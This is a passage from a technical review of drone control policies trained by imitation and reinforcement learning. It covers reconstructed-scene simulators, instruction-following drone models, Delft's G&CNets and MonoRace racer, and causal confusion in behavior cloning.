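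In the sparser forest, the policy trained with the stand-in flew 110.3 m on average, beyond the 40 m needed for success. It matched the policy trained with simulated events in both phases, and its second phase took 1.86 hours instead of 52.44. Preparing the event data and running the first phase took another 197 hours, but developers can reuse that work for later policies.

It beat behavior cloning by two flights out of ten at each density, and each method was trained only once. DAgger alone did badly because it was limited to the same million simulated steps of training.

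On a real quadrotor, the policy completed all five indoor courses, which had up to ten cylindrical obstacles, and reached a peak speed of 9.8 m/s. The researchers did not fly the weaker policies because a crash at that speed would have been too costly, so they compared the policy with behavior cloning only in simulation.

An external motion-capture system also measured the real drone's position and movement, which would not be possible in a forest without such a system. Without these measurements, the policy succeeded in only 50% of simulated flights in the sparser forest, compared with 20% for behavior cloning. A single event camera cannot directly measure the drone's speed, because a near object that passes slowly can produce the same signal as a distant one that passes quickly. The learner in *An End-to-end Flight Control Network for High-speed UAV Obstacle Avoidance* (2026) receives depth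 images and the drone's state as well as events, and it too imitates a planner with full knowledge of the obstacles.

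## Camera policies trained in reconstructed scenes

Loquercio and colleagues trained their network on depth images because a simulator can reproduce depth without imitating light and texture. Gaussian splatting makes realistic color available too, by building the simulator from photographs. Software represents a place as a cloud of soft blobs, often millions of them, each with its own position, shape, color and opacity. It adjusts these values until pictures rendered from the cloud match the photographs. It can then render the place from new viewpoints, as long as the photographs cover the area.

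An expert can therefore fly thousands of demonstrations in a copy of a real room, and the learner gets a realistic camera image for every moment. But the copy keeps the furniture and lighting as they were on the day the room was filmed.

### From a short video to 180,000 examples

*SOUS VIDE* (Low, Adang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method developed at Stanford University for training camera policies in reconstructed scenes. The researchers walk through a room with a handheld camera for two or three minutes, and within an hour they have a simulator that renders up to 130 images a second. The simulator uses a simple flight model with ten values for the drone's position, velocity and orientation.

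The expert is an MPC that knows the simulated drone's exact state, mass and thrust. Its only job is to keep the drone on a route, which the researchers laid through waypoints they had picked by hand. At each step it minimizes

Σ (δxᵀQ δx + δuᵀR δu)

Here δx and δu are the deviations of the state and the command from their planned values, and Q and R are weights. The sum has no term for obstacles, so the drone avoids a ladder only because the planned route avoids it.

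To record corrections as well, the simulator starts many short flights at every point along the route. Each flight starts with a randomly shifted position, velocity and orientation, and the drone's mass and thrust strength are also random. The MPC steers the drone back to the route while the simulator renders the camera's view. Much like noise injection, this gives the network labels for states off the route, but the developers have to decide in advance how far from the route the flights may start.

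For the main tests, Low and colleagues generated 180,000 pairs of observations and commands for one 15-second route, which went through a gate, under a ladder and ended with a stop in front of a monitor. The network issues 20 commands a second, so this is equivalent to two and a half hours of flying, or 600 passes along the route. Training took about 12 hours on a desktop computer.

The network runs on board and commands thrust and angular rates. It receives the color image along with height, velocity and orientation from inexpensive sensors. It has no measurement of the drone's horizontal position, so it must infer the drone's progress along the route from the image alone.

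### Adapting to a different vehicle

A heavier drone accelerates less for the same thrust command. The flight model represents this with c, the thrust coefficient divided by the mass. Low and colleagues first train a small history network to estimate the thrust coefficient and the mass from the drone's recent motion. They then freeze this network and train the rest of the policy, which takes the output of the history network's second-to-last layer as an input.

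The same number can also absorb forces that have nothing to do with mass. If f is the thrust command and a is the extra acceleration along the direction of thrust, the best-fitting value is about

ĉ ≈ c + a/f

High-speed drag and the air cushion near the ground act largely along that direction. A purely sideways gust on a level drone acts across it and leaves ĉ unchanged. The policy therefore has to correct for the gust using the measured velocity and the image.

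On the real drone, the full network completed all five flights cleanly and strayed from the route by 17 cm on average. Without the history network, it completed three of five and strayed by 65 cm on average. A version that skipped the separate first training stage crashed in four of five. Low and colleagues also tried passing on the final estimate of mass and thrust instead of the layer before it, and only one flight in five was clean. They suspect a feedback loop in which a poor estimate makes the drone fly badly, which makes the next estimate worse.

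### The 105 flights

Of the 105 real flights the paper highlights, only 25 tested a disturbance, while 20 compared versions of the network and 60 covered other routes. The first row of the table shows the full network's undisturbed flights, and the other rows show the disturbance tests. A flight counted as clean if the drone kept to the route, faced the right way and touched nothing.

| Change | Clean flights | Average distance from route | Share of route flown within 30 cm |
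|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 17 cm | 96% |
| Four people moving in view | 5 of 5 | 19 cm | 86% |
| 350 g payload (30% more weight) | 5 of 5 | 20 cm | 80% |
| Gust from a leaf blower | 5 of 5 | 20 cm | 82% |
| Light dimmed to 40% | 4 of 5 | 24 cm | 64% |
| Objects removed or covered | 0 of 5 | 49 cm | 25% |

Low and colleagues give the wind speed as 40 m/s (144 km/h, or hurricane force) in both the abstract and the body of the paper. However, the drone only flew past a leaf blower, and they do not report where in the jet they measured the speed. The test is evidence of how the drone handles a short, narrow push of air, but it doesn't show that the drone could fly in a 40 m/s wind.

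The payload result is more convincing, though its explanation is uncertain. The extra weight should have lowered c from 6.03 to 4.62, but the history network's estimate differed noticeably. Low and colleagues believe the network was also compensating for errors in the simple thrust model.

With the light dimmed to 40%, the drone failed to keep the black monitor in view at the end of one flight. In darker conditions, it drifted off course from the start of every flight. The abstract's "60% changes in ambient brightness" refers only to dimming, since no test used brighter light.

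The policy performed worst when the room was changed. The researchers took away the gate, the ladder and the monitor and hung white cloth over the pillars beside the gate. Four of the five flights still reached the final position, but facing the wrong way, and the fifth drifted off course. The drone bumped into the covered pillars and repeatedly flew through the space where the ladder's rungs had been, apparently because it had been using the ladder to judge how to pass under it. According to the abstract, however, the policy is robust to shifting or removing objects.

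The people in the second row were a visual distraction. The expert's cost function has no term for obstacles and the training images contained no people, so the policy was never trained to avoid a person standing on its route.

Low and colleagues trained three more policies for the 60 flights on other routes. The first flew 30 times on a route twice as long. Of these flights, 23 were clean, 4 had minor collisions from which the drone recovered, and 3 ended in crashes. If the risk per second was the same on the shorter route, about 88% of flights there would be clean, and five in a row would be clean about half the time. The perfect scores in the table are therefore weak evidence of reliability. The second policy flew in a cluttered workshop with obstacles as little as 1 m apart, and 13 of its 15 flights were clean. The third learned three routes in one room and completed all 15 flights without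 a collision, but on one route it always flew too low and overshot the end.

Each of these policies flew only in the place it was trained for. Low and colleagues describe the policies as highly optimized for a single environment, and did not test them in an unseen place, with a new obstacle on the route, in a steady wind or under two disturbances at once. A new building needs a new video and another half day of processing and training.

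Other groups have also focused on places they had already reconstructed. In *Crazyflow*, Schuck, Rath and colleagues (2026) cut the whole process to less than an hour and a half, including about 14 minutes to train the policy. Their simulator can render splats at up to 38,000 images a second, which makes DAgger-style training practical. A small quadrotor then reached ten goals in a row in the reconstructed room, with a workstation computing its commands.

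Miao, Shen and Mitra (2025), in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Visual Quadrotor Control with Hard Constraints*, used a neural radiance field, which stores the scene in a neural network instead of a cloud of blobs. Their policy estimates the drone's position from each image and also receives the surveyed position of the next gate. During training, they added errors like those of the real estimator to the position estimates but kept the expert's command the same. In simulation, the drone passed every gate on three tracks. In real flights at about 1 m/s, it passed 115 of 120 gates. All five misses were on the same track, where it missed one gate in eight.

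### Places that look alike

A policy that navigates by camera can also fail in an unchanged room if two parts of the course look the same. In *Training-free Behavior Cloning*, a September 2026 study from the same Stanford laboratory, the drone failed two of its ten figure-eight flights for this reason. The crossing in the middle of the course looked like the start and end, but the drone had to use different openings of the same gate at these places.

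This method keeps the recorded demonstrations and searches them during flight, instead of training a network on them. For the figure-eight, the recordings were four flights of about 34 seconds each. At each step, the software looks for recorded moments that resemble the drone's last two seconds and finds a weighted mix of them that reproduces those two seconds. It then applies the same weights to the commands that followed those moments and adds a small fitted correction. If the mix is 70% of one moment and 30% of another, and the commands that followed were turns of 20 and 10 degrees a second, the result is a turn of 17 degrees a second, before the correction is added.

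If the best match comes from the wrong part of the course, the drone receives a command that was correct somewhere else. But the developers can trace the mistake to a particular recording, which is hard to do with a network trained on the recordings.

A possible remedy is to keep track of progress. The software can multiply the weight of each recorded moment by

exp(−|t − t̂| / τ)

where t is the moment's place in its own demonstration, from 0 to 1, t̂ is the drone's estimated progress and τ sets how strict the rule is. With τ = 0.1, a drone near the end of the course (t̂ = 0.95) would reduce a look-alike moment from the start (t = 0.05) to about 0.01% of its weight. But the software estimates progress from the moments it selected one step earlier, so a wrong match can also corrupt the estimate.

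The method needs much less data and preparation than SOUS VIDE, but it also has far fewer examples of recovery. SOUS VIDE's larger data set would not by itself resolve the confusion, just as more labels did not help the forest drone with trunks outside its view. Low and colleagues taught one policy several routes by giving the network an extra input that describes the route. The policy could then fly the same path in either direction.

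### Drones that follow written instructions

Developers build a vision-language-action model by taking a network already trained on large amounts of images and text and adding a part that outputs movements. A user can type "fly to the red cube", and the model has to find the cube in the camera image and fly there. Developers still train it to fly mostly by imitation, usually of an expert that is given the position of everything in the scene.

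*OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) generated about 72,000 flights in 13 simulated places, seven of which are splats of real university campuses and disaster ruins. Software chose a landmark and a starting point, then used information about the scene to compute a path. A language model wrote the matching instructions, and human reviewers rejected about 40% of them. The policy first imitated flights from nine of the places, then practiced 4,000 tasks by reinforcement learning, with penalties for collisions, so its results are not due to imitation alone.

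In *Exp2VLA*, Dang, Rajendran and colleagues (2026) used an expert that was itself a policy trained by reinforcement learning and that received the target's exact coordinates. They recorded 1,500 simulated five-second flights toward a red cube, a green cone or a blue cylinder, and used them to fine-tune an existing model of about four billion parameters.

*FlyMirage* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to generate the places as well. One model described a scene, another drew it, and a third turned the text and picture into a splat. Each scene cost about $2 and took about an hour. A conventional planner flew more than 110,000 trajectories, averaging just under 5 m in length, through 1,100 of these scenes. Because none of the scenes exists, every real place was new to the model fine-tuned on this data.

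| Model and test | Familiar | New | Success means |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlyV2, simulation | 62.9% of 800 | 52.7% of 300 | stops within 25 m of the goal |
| OpenFlyV2, real flights | 48 of 100 for both together | no separate figure | passes landmarks in order, stops near the last |
| Exp2VLA, simulation | 65.0% of 1,500 | 51.7% of 1,500 | comes within 0.6 m of the goal |
| FlyMirage, real flights | none | 5 of 10 indoors, 5 of 10 outdoors | completes the navigation task |

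OpenFlyV2's real flights took place at two sites that were in its training data and two that were not. Liu and colleagues published only the combined rate, so readers can't tell how well the drone flew at the unseen sites. The simulated results suggest a drop of about ten percentage points in unseen places. The model also had trouble stopping. In simulated tests before reinforcement learning, it entered the goal area in 68% of runs but ended successfully in only 57%, so in about one run in nine it reached the goal area but failed to stop there.

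For Exp2VLA, "new" means familiar shapes in different colors, and the average combines very different success rates. The drone reached a red cylinder in 75% of runs, a green cube in 51% and a blue cone in 29%. When a red cube was the only object in the scene, it succeeded in 84% of runs. A drone that flew this well but chose among three objects at random would succeed in about 28%, so the result for the blue cone is no better than guessing. The test was also easier than it sounds, because each color and each shape appeared only once in the scene, so either word alone was enough to identify the target. Placing a blue cube next to the blue cone would be a stricter test.

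FlyMirage's ten indoor flights are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The same model trained on an older data set succeeded in 3 of 10 flights indoors and 1 of 10 outdoors. A larger simulated test in scans of real buildings gives better evidence that the generated scenes helped, with 55.4% success against 23.6% over about 200 flights. When Li and colleagues trained the model on only the residential scenes, success fell to 45.1%.

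### What slow inference costs in the air

A ground robot can usually stand still while a large model computes its next move. A quadrotor can hover, but hovering drains its battery and leaves it exposed to gusts, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover at all. The effect of a delay depends on the kind of command. If SOUS VIDE's network commanded a tilt rate of 60 degrees a second, the drone would tilt by 3 degrees over the intended 50 milliseconds, but by 60 degrees if the next command came a full second later. The three instruction-following models therefore command velocities or waypoints and leave the balancing to a fast flight controller.

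Exp2VLA's drone executes 50 velocity commands, about one second of flight, before the model processes another image. At its top speed of 2 m/s, the drone covers 2 m on old information, more than three times the 0.6 m threshold for success. Dang and colleagues tried a smaller model, but it was only slightly faster and succeeded in just 15% of runs with three objects. The larger model did not fit on the drone's computer, so in demonstrations with a real drone, a workstation sent the commands over a network.

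FlyMirage's model runs on a remote server. The drone sends an image, receives one waypoint and requests the next as it approaches the first. A slow reply delays the drone, and a broken connection leaves it without a new goal. A conventional planner flies the drone to each waypoint and avoids obstacles, so the learned model does not have to react in time to avoid a branch.

OpenFlyV2 runs entirely on board and predicts 12 waypoints at a time, ten times a second. To reach this speed, Liu and colleagues compressed the record of earlier images and movements, which cut one stage of the computation from 80 to 20 milliseconds. The drone also computes the next set of waypoints while it flies the current one, so it does not have to stop. But the commands it executes during the computation are already fixed, so a new image can change only the path after them. At 5 m/s, the drone flies half a meter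 between predictions.

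## Neural copies of optimal controllers in Delft, and the move to reinforcement learning

Since 2019, researchers at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) and the European Space Agency have worked with what they call guidance and control networks, or G&CNets. These are far smaller than the large instruction-following models, small enough to run hundreds of times a second on the drone's own processor. A G&CNet turns the drone's measured state directly into low-level commands, without planning a path first.

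The first expert was an optimal-control solver, a program that computes a whole trajectory from a starting state to a target and repeatedly adjusts it to improve it by a chosen measure. This takes too long to do in flight, so the researchers ran the solver in advance for many starting states and trained the network on the results by behavior cloning. By 2025 they had stopped using imitation for their racing drone and trained its network by trial and error instead.

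### Energy-optimal and time-optimal flight

The solver minimizes

J = (1 − ε)T + ε ∫ ‖u‖² dt

T is the flight time, and u contains the rotor commands, each between 0 (slowest) and 1 (fastest). The integral stands for the energy used. Setting ε = 1 ignores time and gives an energy-optimal flight with smooth commands. Setting ε = 0 gives a time-optimal flight, which usually means accelerating as hard as possible and then braking as hard as possible, so the rotors jump between their lowest and highest speeds. Engineers call this bang-bang control. For one start and target, *Guidance & Control Networks for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight* (Origer, De Wagter and colleagues, 2023) gives calculated times of 1.2 seconds for the time-optimal flight and 1.65 seconds for the energy-optimal one.

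They also point out that, in theory, each state has a single optimal command. The labels therefore don't conflict, unlike those from a pilot who passes some trees on the left and others on the right.

The first real flights were promising. In *Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations*, Li, Öztürk and colleagues (2019) ran the solver on 250,000 trajectories in a vertical plane. It solved 214,210 of them, which gave the network almost 14 million training examples. On a Parrot Bebop, a small consumer quadrotor, the network commanded thrust and pitch acceleration, while conventional software carried out these commands and kept the drone from drifting sideways.

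The researchers flew the drone to three targets 5 m ahead, ten times each. With ε = 0.2, the network took 1.88 to 1.96 seconds on average, depending on the target. A conventional controller that followed a smooth precomputed path took 2.10 to 2.63 seconds. The network saved 9% to 25% of the time in these flights; the "up to 60%" in the paper's conclusion comes from simulation. However, the drone strayed 15 to 28 cm from its predicted path with the network, but only 6 or 7 cm from its planned path with the conventional controller.

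### Why full-on, full-off commands are hard to copy

To see how the objective affects copying, Origer and colleagues trained 20 networks on data sets of the same size, each with a different ε. The error on held-out data rose from 1.12% for energy-optimal flight to 1.43% at ε = 0.5, 3.35% at ε = 0.1 and 8.37% for fully time-optimal flight.

The cause is the switch from full speed to minimum speed, where the correct command drops from 1 to 0 while the state barely changes. A network tends to replace this step with a slope, so it commands medium speeds around the switch. It may also switch slightly too early or too late.

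A large error can come from very small mistakes in timing. The percentages are root-mean-square errors, so an error of 8.37% could mean that the command is perfect 99.3% of the time and completely reversed for the other 0.7%, or about 8 milliseconds of a 1.2-second flight.

Such a mistake matters because a time-optimal plan already uses full braking. A drone that starts braking late cannot compensate by braking harder, as it could if the plan used only half strength. At 10 m/s, a delay of 0.1 seconds moves the braking point by 1 m, and the drone overshoots.

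Origer and colleagues found it hard to keep flight stable in simulation at ε = 0.1 or below. The simulated drone obeyed exactly the equations that the solver had used, so copying errors alone were enough to make stable flight difficult. More data, longer training or a larger network can reduce these errors, but a larger network runs more slowly on board. They used ε = 0.5 as a compromise for the real flights whose lap times they report.

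### An unmodeled turning moment

In the 2019 flights, conventional software between the network and the rotors corrected many errors. *End-to-end Neural Network Based Optimal Quadcopter Control* (Ferede, de Croon and colleagues, 2023) removed that software and had the network command the four rotor speeds directly. It used energy-optimal trajectories, which are easier to copy.

In simulation, the drone flew consistently from one corner of a 3 × 4 m rectangle to the next. When the real drone flew forward, it lost too much height, picked up too much speed and overshot the corner. Ferede and colleagues compared the measured forces and turning moments with the model's and found a persistent difference in the pitch moment, which tips the nose up or down. An effect missing from the model's equations was pushing the real drone's nose down.

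Because the Bebop is light, a small extra pitch moment of 0.04 N m would tip it by about 9 degrees in a tenth of a second if nothing opposed it. The network reacts to the tilt, but its reactions are optimal for a drone without this moment, so the error keeps coming back.

The researchers did not try to find an equation for the missing effect. They gave the solver drones with a constant extra moment about each axis, chosen at random for every trajectory, and trained a new network that received these three moments as additional inputs. In flight, the drone estimates them by subtraction:

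extra moment = moment calculated from the measured rotation − moment predicted by the model

The gyroscope readings are noisy, so the estimate needs smoothing, which delays it slightly. The method therefore helps with errors that change slowly, such as those from an unbalanced load, but not with sudden ones. With the extra inputs, the real drone overshot much less, though it still used more time and energy than the simulated one.

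Ferede and colleagues then flew four laps with this network and compared it with a conventional controller that followed precomputed paths at various speeds. The fastest conventional flight was faster than the network, but the network used less energy than any conventional flight. They also hung a weight on one side of the drone, producing a moment of 0.06 N m, more than the 0.04 N m covered in training. The network flew more slowly with the weight but still finished ahead of every conventional flight that didn't crash. The conventional controller was at a disadvantage in this test because it had to follow a fixed path, while the network could choose a slower and wider one.

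### A misjudged rotor speed

Origer and colleagues suspected another part of the model, the maximum rotor speed. Their solver used a limit of 12,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), but the Bebop reached only about 11,300. Since thrust grows roughly with the square of rotor speed, the model allowed about 13% more thrust than the drone could produce. The drone's limit also fell by about 1 rpm every second as the battery drained.

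They added the rotor speed limit as an input to the network and trained it on trajectories with different limits. In flight, a small program called a peak tracker compares the rotor speed expected from the command with the measured speed. If the rotor falls short by enough over a short period, the program sets the limit to the highest speed it has just measured. It can correct only a limit that is too high. If the limit is too low, the rotor is never commanded to spin faster, so the program cannot measure its true maximum.

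On the real drone, the program corrected an initial guess of 12,000 rpm within 0.2 seconds of the start. The drone then stayed closer to the intended path than in flights where the researchers deliberately gave the network a limit 500 or 1,000 rpm too high, though it could fly even with an error of 1,000 rpm. To the researchers' surprise, the rotor limit was not the main cause of the gap between simulation and reality, at least at ε = 0.5. They expect it to matter more in fully time-optimal flight.

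On a 4 × 3 m track, a network trained for nearly the correct rpm limit flew the first lap in 3.22 seconds, compared with 3.46 for a conventional controller, and the second in 2.88 seconds, compared with 2.70. The researchers acknowledge that the network had an advantage because the conventional controller assumed a limit of 12,000 rpm.

### A perfect copy of the wrong optimum

Both 2023 studies illustrate how a copy can inherit its expert's faults, which also happens with copies of MPC. Suppose a drone is descending at 4 m/s and must brake as late as possible to stop at the ground. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its maximum deceleration. If the solver uses a value of 5 m/s² for a, it calculates that braking should start at 1.6 m. If the drone can manage only 4 m/s², braking should start at 2 m. With a perfect copy of the solver, the drone starts braking at 1.6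 m and hits the ground at about 1.8 m/s.

Measuring the rotor speed does not prevent this crash, because the measurements show that the rotors are too weak only when the drone commands full speed, and by then it is too late to brake.

Training on both kinds of drone does not solve the problem either, unless the network can tell them apart. At 2 m, the solver's label is full thrust for the weak drone and minimum thrust for the strong one. A network trained with squared error learns an intermediate thrust, which is too little for the weak drone. When the type of drone is uncertain, the sensible choice is to brake at 2 m in both cases, although the strong drone loses a little time. The solver never demonstrates this strategy because it computes each label for a known drone.

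### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the policy tries commands in a simulator instead of being given the correct ones. It receives a reward, a number that is higher when the flight goes better. Training makes commands that led to higher total rewards more likely. If the simulator uses weak and strong drones at random and penalizes crashes, braking early gives a better average result, so the policy can learn to do it.

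Origer and colleagues had already pointed out in 2023 that a network trained by reinforcement learning can learn to deal with uncertainty if the developers randomly vary the simulator, which is particularly useful when their model leaves something out. They noted that imitation can handle such effects too, as the extra moment inputs had shown. But those inputs covered one known kind of error, which the drone had to be able to measure. A simulator can vary dozens of properties at once, including ones that the drone cannot measure in flight.

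*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the racing drone that the Delft group built this way. The work appeared in *Science Robotics* on October 14, 2026, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. The drone's control network has three layers of 64 neurons and about 10,000 weights, and it sends commands to the four motors 500 times a second. Its inputs are the drone's position, velocity and orientation relative to the next gate, the position and direction of the gate after that, and the drone's rotation rates and motor speeds.

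Separate software processes the images from a single camera, and the network does not receive them. The software finds the gates, calculates the drone's position from their corners and combines this position with measurements from the motion sensors. It needs a map of the gates to do this, although Live Science reports that the drone flew without a preloaded one.

### How MonoRace trained

At every simulated step, the reward depended mainly on how much closer the drone had come to the next gate. M17, one of the networks used in the competition, earned 1 point per meter of progress and lost 10 points for a crash, which also ended the attempt. Other terms penalized fast rotation, passing far from a gate's center and pointing the camera away from the next gate.

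An early network learned to switch the motors almost entirely between minimum and maximum, although the reward had no term that explicitly rewarded such "bang-bang" commands. The motors overheated, so the researchers added a penalty for large changes in the motor commands.

The simulator changed the drone's properties for every attempt. For M17, most of them, such as thrust, drag and the effect of each rotor on rotation, varied by up to 40% or 50% around their measured values. The highest rotor speed varied by up to 33%, compared with the 6% overestimate that Origer and colleagues had corrected on the Bebop. The simulated gates were 0.45 m wide, while the real openings measured 1.5 m. The narrower gates left room for errors in the drone's estimated position and for its size, since the simulator treated it as a point.

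More robust networks flew more slowly. The fastest network, M16, started from M17 and was trained with less variation in some important properties, including 15% for thrust. The most reliable one, M23, was trained with about 50% variation and completed 88.4% of 43 real flights, but its best time was about 23 seconds, compared with 16 for M16.

In the 2022 comparison of command layers, direct motor commands failed as soon as the simulated air and timing changed. MonoRace shows that they don't always fail this way. Its network ran on the flight controller itself, which kept delays short, and had trained on a wide range of drones.

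### The race in Abu Dhabi

Bahnam and colleagues, whose team took part in the competition, date it to April 11 and 12, 2025. Popular Science puts it in November 2025, but the team is the better source. The drones had to fly two laps of an indoor course with 11 gates. The organizers supplied the drones and did not allow motion capture or any other outside help.

MonoRace's best time was 16.56 seconds, and its top speed on the course was 28.23 m/s (about 102 km/h, though TU Delft's announcement gives 95.8 km/h). The drone won the time trial for autonomous systems and then a knockout tournament in which it raced against three former world champions. An autonomous drone from the University of Zurich, also using reinforcement learning, had already beaten champions in 2022, but on a track that its developers controlled.

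The knockout wins over the human pilots are limited evidence of MonoRace's lead, because the official results list no finishing time for the human in any of the three heats, and none for MonoRace either in the final. Two of the three pilots finished other heats, and their best times, 19.71 and 20.74 seconds, are better evidence of that lead.

Bahnam and colleagues also flew each network 100 times in simulation with every property varied by up to 30%. About 90% of these flights succeeded, and the average times were close to the real ones. The simulated crash rates matched the real ones less closely, because the simulator left out the errors in the drone's estimate of its own position.

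Those errors caused some of the real crashes. In hard turns, vibration and acceleration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, and its readings became wildly wrong. The researchers therefore had the software use the model's predicted acceleration whenever the measurement differed too much from it. This reversed the 2023 approach, in which measurements corrected the model. M17 completed two of four flights without this correction and all three with it. Seven flights are very few, but recordings from a crash support the explanation, since the corrected estimate showed the drone heading for the gate it hit.

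The drone could not detect other aircraft. In a race with four autonomous drones, it caught up with a slower one, flew into it and finished third.

### Is reinforcement learning better than copying?

MonoRace flew much faster than any of the Delft copies, but the two kinds of network never competed under the same conditions.

| | Copies, 2019 | Copies, 2023 | MonoRace, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from | solver | solver | reward |
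| Strongest thrust | not comparable | about 1.7 times weight | about 7 times weight |
| Command | thrust and pitch acceleration | rotor speeds | motor commands |
| Position measured by | motion capture | motion capture | onboard camera and sensors |
| Course | one target 5 m ahead | 3 × 4 m rectangle | 11 gates, 76 × 18 m |

The more powerful drone and longer course favored MonoRace, while motion capture favored the copies. A fair test would train both kinds of network for the same drone, with the same variations in its physics, and fly them on the same track.

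*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another team's entry in the same race, which used a conventional planner and reached 43.2 km/h in the time trial, less than half of MonoRace's top speed. Neither system copied an expert. They differed in how they located the gates and estimated their own position as well as in how they chose commands, so the gap in speed does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

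Results from obstacle avoidance are also hard to interpret. In the 2026 forest simulations with event cameras, the best copies matched the success rates of their teacher, which was trained by reinforcement learning. But the teacher received the obstacle distances directly, so the equal success rates show that the copying worked well, not that imitation and reinforcement learning are equally good for flying through a forest. A direct comparison would require training a controller by reinforcement learning on the same camera signals.

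### Where copying survives

Developers still use imitation partly because reinforcement learning needs a very large number of attempts. MonoRace's simulator could supply millions because it calculated only the drone's motion and did not render images. For a policy that flies from camera images, copying a teacher that trained without a camera can take less computation than reinforcement learning.

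A policy can also copy a controller before reinforcement learning begins. An untrained policy crashes almost at once, so its early attempts contain little information about good flying. One that has already copied a working controller can reach the parts of the task it needs to learn from. OpenFlyV2, an instruction-following model, was trained in this order. However, the policy may keep some of the expert's habits after further training if better behavior is very different from what it copied. MonoRace learned to fly without first copying a controller.

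To train RAPTOR, the policy that flew ten real quadrotors of very different sizes, its developers generated 1,000 different simulated quadrotors and used reinforcement learning to train a separate teacher for each. They then trained a single small network to imitate all the teachers.

RAPTOR's network uses its memory to handle the problem of the weak and the strong drone, whose teachers give different commands in the same state. After a few commands, the drone's response indicates whether it is light or heavy, and the network can imitate the teachers of similar drones. It does not need a separate estimate of the mass or the rotor limit. But the drone must first move enough to reveal its properties, so a sudden change in the vehicle during a maneuver can still leave the network briefly imitating the wrong teachers.

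## A simulated forest flight in which the copy repeated its last command

RAPTOR's network uses its memory of the last few moments to identify the kind of drone it is flying, but information about the recent past can also make a copy fail. In the simulated forest flights of *Aero-VPA*, a preprint of November 2026, the network received its own last command as an input and learned to issue nearly the same command again. Its commands matched the expert's almost perfectly on recorded flights, but in closed-loop tests the drone never finished a mission.

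The study has several limits. Yeonseok Lee of the company SLING AI wrote it alone and tested the drone only in simulation, among motionless vertical trunks and without wind. Lee trained each version of the policy once, so differences between versions may come from chance in training. An October edition of the preprint set out five hypotheses and the criteria for judging them, but the November flights tested none of these hypotheses. The code, policies and flight records are public, so outsiders can recompute the success rates. They cannot repeat the analysis of what the network had learned, because the expert's recordings are not public.

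### 5.5 million frames and no completed mission

The expert was a planner with an exact map of every trunk. Lee recorded its flights through 200 simulated forests, which gave about 5.5 million frames with color and depth. The policy receives the current image, the direction and distance to the next waypoint, and the drone's tilt, rotation and velocity. It also receives the last command sent to the PX4 flight controller. It predicts velocities and turning speeds for the next 0.32 seconds and replaces this prediction with a new one about 30 times a second.

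Each test mission had three to six waypoints, 10 to 40 m apart, in a forest not used in training. Lee tested three versions trained by behavior cloning, and each failed all 60 of its missions. The main version crashed in 52% of its missions and ran out of time in the rest. A software fault delayed the commands at the start of the first mission in each forest, but this affected only one mission in five.

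On 5,000 expert frames held out from training, the main version had a median error of 0.02 m/s. Even if that error always pointed the same way, it would move the drone only 1.2 m off course in a minute. In situations that a later policy reached in flight, the same network had a median error of 0.50 m/s, 25 times as large, and 22% of its commands pointed more than 45 degrees away from the expert's.

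### Causal confusion

A network trained on recordings learns which inputs accompany a command, whether or not they are the reason for it. This can lead to a failure called causal confusion, which *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates with a car. Suppose the camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings the light predicts braking very well, so the network can learn to brake when the light is on. When the network drives the car, the light comes on only if the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light never starts braking.

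Extra information can therefore make a copy worse. De Haan and colleagues tested this in five simulated tasks and games by showing the network the previous command. In the game Pong, the network with the extra input had a lower error on held-out recordings but scored worse when it played. They also cite a driving-simulator experiment in which adding the car's past positions improved the fit to held-out data, but average collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5.

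The most common form is the copycat problem. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) explain it in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* using a car at a red light. Suppose a driver brakes until the light turns green and then accelerates, and a 10-second recording captures this at 30 images a second. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong on only one of the 300 images, but in a real car it would keep repeating its own braking and never leave the light.

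They expect the problem when an expert's successive actions are very similar and the policy's inputs reveal the previous action. Both conditions held in *Aero-VPA*, where the expert's last command typically differed from the next by only about 0.02 m/s. A program that repeated the last command would therefore have had about the same offline error as the trained network.

Repeating the last command works on recorded data because each new frame supplies the expert's last command, so an error in one frame does not affect the next. In flight, the policy receives its own last command, including any error. If the policy adds an error of 0.01 m/s in the same direction at each of its 30 decisions a second, the velocity is wrong by 0.3 m/s after one second. After five seconds the drone is almost 4 m off course, and a policy that only repeats commands cannot correct this.

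### Swapping one input at a time

To find out which inputs the network relied on, Lee took a recorded frame and replaced one input with the corresponding input from another frame. If the network uses the image to choose its path, for example, swapping the image should change its command. For comparison, the expert's commands for two frames differed by a median of 1.13 m/s.

Replacing the last command changed the policy's output by a median of 0.85 m/s and brought it to within 0.31 m/s of the expert's command for the other frame. Replacing the image or the goal changed the output by only 0.01 m/s, so on these frames the output hardly depended on the trees or the goal.

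The swap test cannot rule out that the network is able to use images, because it creates combinations that never occur in flight, such as an image of one place with the motion from another. After a round of DAgger, for example, swapping the image on expert frames still changed the command by only 0.02 m/s. In situations the policy had reached itself, the median change was 0.17 m/s, and in a tenth of cases it was at least 1.41 m/s.

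Another cloned version, which did not receive the last command, copied the measured velocity instead. PX4 makes the drone follow its velocity commands, so the measured velocity roughly matches recent commands after a delay and nearly equals them in steady flight. Replacing the velocity input with one from another frame changed this policy's output by 1.17 m/s, to within 0.21 m/s of that frame's label. Its offline error was only 0.04 m/s, but it crashed in 70% of its missions, mostly into the ground.

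### Offline error and success in flight

Studies of self-driving cars had found a similarly weak link between offline error and driving ability. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes a comparison of 45 driving models in which the correlation between mean squared error and closed-loop success was only 0.39, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 15% of the variation in success. The correlation for mean absolute error was above 0.6.

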